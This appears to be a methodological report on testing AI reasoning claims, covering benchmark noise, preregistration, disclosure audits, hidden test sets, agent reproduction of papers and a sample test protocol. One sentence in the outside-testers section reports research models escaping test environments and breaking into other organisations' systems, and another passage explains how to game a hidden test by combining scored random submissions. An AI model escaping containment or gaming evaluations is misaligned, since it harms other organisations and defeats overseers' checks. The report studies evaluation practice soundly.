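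The October round also had only eleven tasks. If the difference between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference would have a standard error of 7.5 points. Despite the tie at 65%, the models' true averages could then differ by 10 points or more in either direction. The tasks all come from one research organisation, whose staff decided what counted as good work.

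Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) chose tasks from a much wider range of work in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They used 206 tasks from eleven fields that they considered most valuable for advanced AI, including chip design, finance and biology, and deliberately left out others, such as government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, though they judged it bad at software engineering. A model can come first on GDPx and still fall short of Epoch's standard, because even the best model tested may produce work that an employer would send back.

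### Rankings and scores

Quanta Magazine quotes the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, calling them "the mistake that made machine learning". He accepts that they are badly flawed but credits them with much of the field's progress.

Hardt has argued elsewhere that benchmark rankings are more dependable than benchmark scores. The best-known evidence comes from the image benchmark ImageNet. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for it, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new images, but their order hardly changed. The old scores were poor estimates of accuracy on new images, but a researcher could usually have used them to pick the better of two models.

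This helps explain how a faulty benchmark can be useful. If an engineer tests two versions of a model on the same broken questions, and the faults lower each version's score by about ten points, the better version still scores higher. The AutomationBench results also fit this pattern. Meta reported scores about twice as high as Anthropic's, but both companies ranked Claude Opus 5 above GPT-5.6 Sol.

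Rankings are much less dependable when the kind of task changes. Recht and colleagues replaced one set of photographs with a similar set, whereas Dehghani and colleagues changed the mix of tasks and got six different winners. The order of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 on Epoch's whole index is reversed on its software engineering benchmarks. A ranking on a single benchmark can also be wrong if the benchmark's faults affect some models more than others, for example if only one of two models saw the answers in training.

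A ranking also cannot support most reasoning claims, because it doesn't show how well any model performs in absolute terms. If ten models all guess, one of them can still rank first. A claim that a model solves 80% of new problems needs the score itself and the settings that produced it, but a ranking is often enough to support a claim that the model solves more of them than last year's model.

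## Preregistration, disclosure and independent checks

Preregistration means publicly recording the hypothesis, test and analysis before seeing the data. It gives testers fewer chances to choose the prompt, stopping point or benchmarks to suit a conclusion, and it lets readers compare the finished study with the plan.

### Fixing the plan in advance

Medical researchers have long registered clinical trials, and psychologists took up the practice after many of their published findings could not be replicated. In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) proposed it for research on language technology. They drafted questions for researchers to answer before starting, with different questions for different kinds of study. They also argued for registered reports, in which reviewers accept or reject a study based on its plan. Because the reviewers haven't seen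 the results, they can't reject a study for having negative ones.

Most of the evidence that registration helps comes from psychology. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, cites a 2015 project that repeated published psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the repeats found one. Preregistered studies also tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. We would expect this pattern if registration prevents selective reporting, but it may also arise because researchers who register choose riskier hypotheses.

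Language models make it easier to search for a pleasing result, because another try takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro examined whether models show anchoring, the human tendency to skew estimates towards a number just heard. The effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative across 2,430 versions of the experiment, which used different models, prompts, questions and rules for outliers. A researcher could have picked one version and accurately reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse.

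### Two studies that fixed their claims first

Zhu and Zhang (2026) planned to test whether a model can predict from part of a solution whether the final answer will be right. Their plan first required the judging model to give consistent readings. It did not, so they never ran the test, and they published the failure in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*. Repeated rankings had to correlate at 0.90 or more but correlated at 0.40. When the researchers sent identical requests the next day, agreement was 0.78, below the required 0.99.

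Without fixed thresholds, the researchers could have decided that 0.78 was good enough and carried on. But preregistration does not ensure that a plan is good, and these thresholds were badly chosen. The differences between the solutions to be ranked were far smaller than the judge's random variation. A pilot of about a thousand calls, 2% of the eventual total, would have shown that neither threshold was within reach.

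In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can predict their own behaviour, such as how often they will abandon a correct answer when a user objects. They used one part of the data to choose settings and specify their claims, then analysed the rest once. Nine of the thirteen prespecified outcomes replicated as stated. If they had written the claims after seeing all the data, they could have worded all thirteen to fit.

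Their study also shows why a successful prediction needs a control. When models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at 0.24. When the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the correlation was 0.28. General knowledge of how AI systems behave therefore explains the first result just as well as a little self-knowledge would, which the researchers could see only because they had included the second question as a control.

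### Exploration, speed and pilots

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents the objections to preregistration as a debate between two invented philosophers, Socart and Zeny. Socart argues that much good research begins without a hypothesis. For example, researchers exploring an early multilingual model found that it transferred knowledge best between languages with similar structures, and they could hardly have known in advance which comparisons would matter. Socart adds that students may avoid such work if registered studies gain prestige. Zeny answers that researchers need not register exploratory studies if they label them as exploratory.

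That is a good answer for reasoning claims. A surprising transcript can suggest a hypothesis, and new problems can then test it. But the label is hard to enforce, because a researcher who finds an unexpected result can search for an older paper that predicted it and claim to have been testing that prediction from the start.

Another worry is that models change within months, while peer review of a plan takes time. Plans without peer review can be quick. Xu and Chen (*What Does a Harness Repair?*, 2026) fixed the plans for four successive studies between 30 September and 3 November 2026. They also cite a stronger design by Thomas and colleagues, who wrote a plan and confirmed it on the first eligible model released afterwards, so they could not have tuned the test to that model's quirks.

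The most serious objection to preregistration is that researchers can run the experiment first and register it later. Socart imagines the Greek physician Hippocrates examining wounded soldiers with two hypotheses in mind, then registering only the one that fits. Anyone with a public benchmark can do the same, and a time stamp on the plan does not rule it out. Registering before the data exist would solve this, but it would allow only one registered study per dataset. Zeny welcomes that limit because it would encourage new test sets, which claims about reasoning need anyway.

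Pilots are often necessary, as Zhu and Zhang learned, so the remedy is to disclose them. Vaccaro's template has researchers report how many prompts and models they tried before registering. Xu and Chen kept a log of what they had already seen, and stated that they wrote their second plan knowing the results of the first study. In their fourth study, they did not record certain file fingerprints before the runs began, so they presented all of its results as descriptions rather than tests. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) dates every change to the plan and reports that related work appeared two days before the plan was final, though Singh did not know of it until later. Readers still have to trust such accounts, but a researcher who wants to hide a pilot now has to make a specific false statement.

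### What reports leave out

Readers can correct for selection if researchers disclose that the published score was the best of ten. REFORMS, a checklist that 19 researchers agreed on in 2024 for scientific studies using machine learning, has 32 questions on topics such as the data, the code and the uncertainty of the results. Zhu and Zhang point out that researchers following REFORMS or two similar checklists must report which version of a model they used, but need not report whether it gives stable answers under that name. In Zhu and Zhang's tests, answers to identical requests differed about as much on the same day as on different days, and they differed on the servers of all four companies tested.

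In May 2026, Moghadasi and Ghaderi, in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored well-known benchmark papers on how much they revealed. Eight of the benchmarks test agents, and four are older tests with fixed questions. Each item earned 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none:

| What the paper should disclose | Agent benchmarks | Classical benchmarks |
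|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, question subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average score | 0.38 | 0.66 |

Moghadasi and Ghaderi's own figures give an agent average of 0.36 without the harness item, so that item does not pull the average down, contrary to their suggestion. Most of the gap comes from costs and vague descriptions of which version and questions the researchers used.

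One person did all the scoring in a single pass, and the researchers say that a second scorer might change two or three entries. Changing three agent entries by half a point each would move the agent average by less than 0.04, so the gap would remain. The choice of papers is a bigger limitation, since twelve famous papers are not a fair sample of the field. The scores also measure only disclosure, so a careful experiment with a poor write-up could score low.

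*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports a larger audit, which found 227 papers that used an AI judge to compare systems. Only about a fifth of the eligible papers reported replication, and 46% reported uncertainty. The researchers then checked 17 published improvements on MT-Bench, an 80-item conversation test. None was larger than the test's noise, so the improvements may still be real, but the test could not have shown that they were.

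Checklists may not explain much of the improvement in the documentation of AI research. In *The embrace of open science*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) analysed 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences over a decade. They found that documentation began to improve before the conferences introduced checklists.

The model's raw answers are often the most useful thing to publish. Singh found that changing only the rule for extracting the final answer moved one model's score on the GSM8K word problems from 23.2% to 56.6%, although the model's text was identical. Readers need the raw answers to catch such a mistake. (Mossel's demand for full transcripts serves a similar purpose for claims of discovery.) Singh also audited 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None came with the answers to the relevant questions or with a threshold, set beforehand, for how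 small a difference would count as equal.

### Hidden questions and outside testers

Some organisers keep their test questions secret so that developers can't train on them or choose a prompt that happens to suit them. But every score the organisers return reveals a little about the answers.

Suppose someone submits 100 sheets of random answers to a hidden test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and is told each sheet's score. Some sheets will score slightly above 50% and others slightly below. The cheat reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, then takes the majority answer to each question across all 100 sheets. The combined sheet will score about 60% on average, even though the cheat hasn't read any of the questions. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described this kind of attack in 2015. Organisers can make it much harder by limiting submissions or reporting only approximate scores.

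Keeping test questions secret also hides their faults. Outsiders discovered that some river-crossing puzzles in Apple's test were impossible to solve because the puzzles were available to read. One compromise is to let a critic inspect the secret questions after promising to keep them confidential.

Outside testers prevent a developer from choosing which of its own runs to publish, but they need access to the model. Holz points out in *Who checks what AI can do?* that people outside the laboratories still cannot see most results from tests of unreleased models. When OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026 that research models had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems, nobody outside could have discovered or verified this. A tester who relies on a developer for early access or money also has a reason not to offend it, and may have to keep the arrangement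 secret, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath.

### AI agents that rerun papers

In July 2026, the research-review company SAI used AI agents to check all 168 papers selected for talks at the machine learning conference ICML. The agents downloaded the code, data and models, ran the experiments and compared the results with the papers. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) reports that SAI completed 105 reproductions. More than 40% of the paper's claims held up in 34 of them, and more than 80% in eight. 程's *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (2026) also reports 34 and eight, but out of 92 papers with at least five checkable claims each. With either total, roughly a third of the papers exceeded 40% and fewer than a tenth exceeded 80%.

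A claim may be true even if an agent fails to reproduce it. The median paper had 28% to 30% of its claims reproduced, or 42% to 50% when SAI left out experiments that it had not run, had stopped early or lacked the hardware for. Many failures came from missing files or broken software, and four papers relied on models that were no longer available. Other problems were harder to excuse. One paper advertised that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version had trained 6.31%. SAI also has a commercial interest in showing that papers need checking.

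Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, organised a larger and cheaper effort. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people with coding agents examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. The papers averaged 16 claims each, so even a low error rate by the judge could affect many papers. If it wrongly rejected 1% of sound claims, a paper with 16 sound claims would have a 15% chance of at least one wrong rejection. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, which is a good reason not to rely on a single rerun.

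Agents can also find problems by reading code. *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, by Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, reports an agent's check of 100 randomly chosen papers. Of these, 87 had released code, but only eight had code that the agent could find for every result it traced. Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of the reported discrepancies and judged two wrong and ten trivial. Their review measures false alarms, not problems the agent missed.

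*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) offers evidence from policy research on missed problems. The best model in July 2026 found 99% of errors, up from about 30% for the best model eighteen months earlier. The 99% comes from a test with one error at a time, and the researchers measured false alarms with a different model.

Large-scale checking works best when journals already publish data and code. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran a language model on 4,452 replication packages from five economics journals and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. They disclosed that Schwartz had worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic.

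A successful rerun can repeat the original mistake. Xu and Chen began with an automated search for a better harness, which had apparently improved a small model's score. The gain held up on new data, but an audit then found that the software had been sending the model the correct answer with each question, in both the original run and the reruns. In a later study, Xu and Chen planted known faults in an evaluation and repeated it through the same software. In 9 of 20 usable cases, the repeat reproduced the distortion and would have seemed to confirm a false result. An independent check is much stronger if the second team writes its own harness or at least inspects what the model receives.

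Few people can afford to rerun papers thoroughly. 机器之心 reports SAI's estimate that the median cost of a full rerun of an ICML paper is about $8,900, with 17 papers above $100,000 and one near $2.2 million. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 participants. That is $15,000 in total, less than the cost of two reruns at SAI's median.

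Researchers also gain little professionally from checking other people's work. *Position* (2025) argues that conferences should open a "Refutations and Critiques" track to give such work a reputable place. NeurIPS, another leading conference, has partly done so by making the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track this year, with 16 accepted papers, according to the challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026).

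### A protocol for one claim

Suppose a developer says, "This model solves unfamiliar logic puzzles as reliably as trained people," and a team that includes a sceptic agrees to test the claim. No test can show that two success rates are exactly equal, so the team first defines "as reliably" as a success rate no more than 5 percentage points below that of trained people, with one attempt per puzzle. It defines "trained people" as adults who have taken a two-hour course and passed a qualifying test.

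The writers invent new rules for every puzzle, without using a language model, and search for similar published puzzles. A program confirms that each puzzle has exactly one solution. The team keeps the puzzles offline until the test and gives the model being tested no web access.

Next comes a pilot on 40 puzzles that the team will not use again. It serves to tune the prompt, set a generous length limit and check that the grader accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. The pilot also helps with the sample size. If each puzzle goes once to the model and once to a person, the number of puzzles depends on the share d on which exactly one of them succeeds, and on the margin m. Singh gives the formula

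n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²

The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of wrongly supporting the claim and an 80% chance of supporting it if the model is exactly as good as people. (Singh uses the formula for claims of equality in both directions, where that chance is really 60%, because the result has to clear two limits.)

If the pilot suggests that people and the model each solve about 85% of the puzzles, and that one succeeds where the other fails on 20%, the formula gives 495 puzzles for a margin of 0.05. But each person will attempt ten puzzles, and some people are better than others, so the results are not fully independent. Allowing for a modest correlation of 0.05 between one person's results raises the number of puzzles to about 640, which requires 64 people.

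Writing and solving 640 puzzles would take 800 hours of paid work, at an hour to write each puzzle and 15 minutes to solve it. With a margin of 10 points, about 160 puzzles would be enough, but a model that failed 24% of them would count as equal to people who failed 15%.

The main control removes one clue from each of 64 puzzles, leaving four possible solutions to each. The writers draw lots beforehand to decide which of the four the missing clue picks out. A model told to give its best guess should name that solution about 16 times, and would name it 24 times or more by chance less than 2% of the time. If it reaches 24, something other than the clues is giving away the answers, and the team will not use the main result to support the claim.

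The team registers the plan, including what it learned from the pilot, along with a digital fingerprint of the puzzle file. This short code would change if anyone altered the file, so the team can keep the puzzles secret now and later prove that it used the originals.

Testing stops after all 640 puzzles, and nobody calculates a score before then. A team that wanted to look earlier would need an anytime-valid test. A server error counts as a failure if it persists after three retries. Answers cut off by the length limit also count as failures, but the team reports a second score that excludes them. Graders do not know whether an answer came from a person or the model.

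The analysis subtracts the people's success rate from the model's and calculates a 90% interval that allows for differences between people. If the pilot estimates hold, the standard error will be about 2 points and the interval will extend 3.3 points either way:

| Model's score minus people's score | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Above −1.7 points | Supported: the whole interval lies above −5 |
| From −8.3 to −1.7 points | Undecided |
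| Below −8.3 points | Refuted: the whole interval lies below −5 |

If a model scored 82% and people scored 85%, the claim would remain undecided. The team would not be allowed to keep adding puzzles until the result became clear, but it could register a second, larger test.

Whatever the result, the team commits to publishing, by a date named in the plan:

- all 640 puzzles, with every answer from the model and from the people
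- the result of the control, and the score with and without cut-off answers
- the exact model version, prompt, harness and length limit, and the cost of the runs
- every prompt tried in the pilot, and every departure from the plan

An outside group receives a second set of puzzles that the team has never run, and repeats the test with its own harness.
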